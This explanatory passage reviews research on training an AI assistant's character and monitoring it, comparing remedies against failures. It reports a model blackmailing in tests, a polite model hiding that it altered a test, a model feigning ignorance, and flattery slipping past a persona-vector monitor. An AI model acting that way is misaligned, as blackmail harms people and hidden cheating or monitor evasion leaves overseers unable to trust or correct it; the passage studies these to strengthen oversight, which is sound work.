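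Kutasov and colleagues also changed how the network represents the Assistant before any chat training, using documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed ordinary difficult conversations, with narration of what the AI was thinking. They probably helped because the network connects the Assistant with AI characters in fiction. But after this training, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap was still present in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can apparently learn a lot about a character's values without fully speaking as that character.

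Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence that such documents affect later training. They trained models on synthetic documents about a specification of the desired character, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values depending on which specification the documents described. The effect of the same fine-tuning examples can therefore depend on what a network has already learned about the Assistant.

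### Does the training last?

A character learned from documents is useful only if it lasts through the rest of training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by applying reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had already been trained on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage over the fourth throughout.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports the opposite for a different model and set of documents. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs.

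The two results may differ because of the later training. Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, which encourage behavior the constitution also calls for. Training a model to reason rewards correct answers and doesn't specifically reward keeping the character. The documents also differed, since Anthropic's gave detailed reasons for Claude's values. Running both sets of documents through both kinds of training would show which difference matters. For now, the OpenAI result is the better guide to what happens when later training doesn't target character, which is increasingly common as developers expand reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics.

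Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some methods generalize much better than others, but it suggests that the better methods have not solved the problem. Lindsey's team now gives priority to monitoring models' activations for misalignment that they don't express in words. Developers need such run-time checks more when they can't rely on training to cover every situation, whichever directions or features the checks use.

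### Three failures

The remedies differ most in which failures they would miss. The table applies each remedy to three failures described earlier. The entries are predictions based on how the remedies work, since nobody has tested them side by side.

| Failure | Floor on the axis | Ceilings on traits | Immersion feature | Training the character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long conversation turns the model into a mystical character | Should correct it | Correct it only if a chosen trait rises | Should correct it | Makes it rarer but cannot stop it once it starts |
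| The model stays plain and polite but hides that it altered a test | Probably misses it | Catch it if a vector covers this kind of deception | Probably misses it | Helps if honesty carries over to coding |
| The model switches to a less informed character to avoid a question | Misses it if both characters are equally assistant-like | Probably miss it | Misses it if neither character is theatrical | Could cause it, if developers train the model to deny what it knows |

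The polite model that hides its cheating is the most worrying of these, because a floor might make it look more like the Assistant. A developer who relied on the floor alone would see a normal projection and a professional tone, so if the single-direction view is wrong, the error would be hard to notice. If the simulator view is wrong, and a model's goals come from reinforcement learning rather than from any character, documents about an honest Assistant might change what the model writes about honesty but have little effect on how it completes a task.

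Using several remedies together helps only if at least one check stays independent of the training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on dilemmas like those in a test makes the test less able to detect misalignment, even when the model has hardly improved elsewhere. Persona vectors could have the same problem. If developers use a sycophancy vector for preventative steering and the model learns to flatter users in a way the vector doesn't capture, the projection on that vector will stay low and a monitor based on it will miss the flattery. A developer who wants to use persona vectors for both steering and monitoring should extract two sets from different data, keep one out of training, and also check the model's behaviour.
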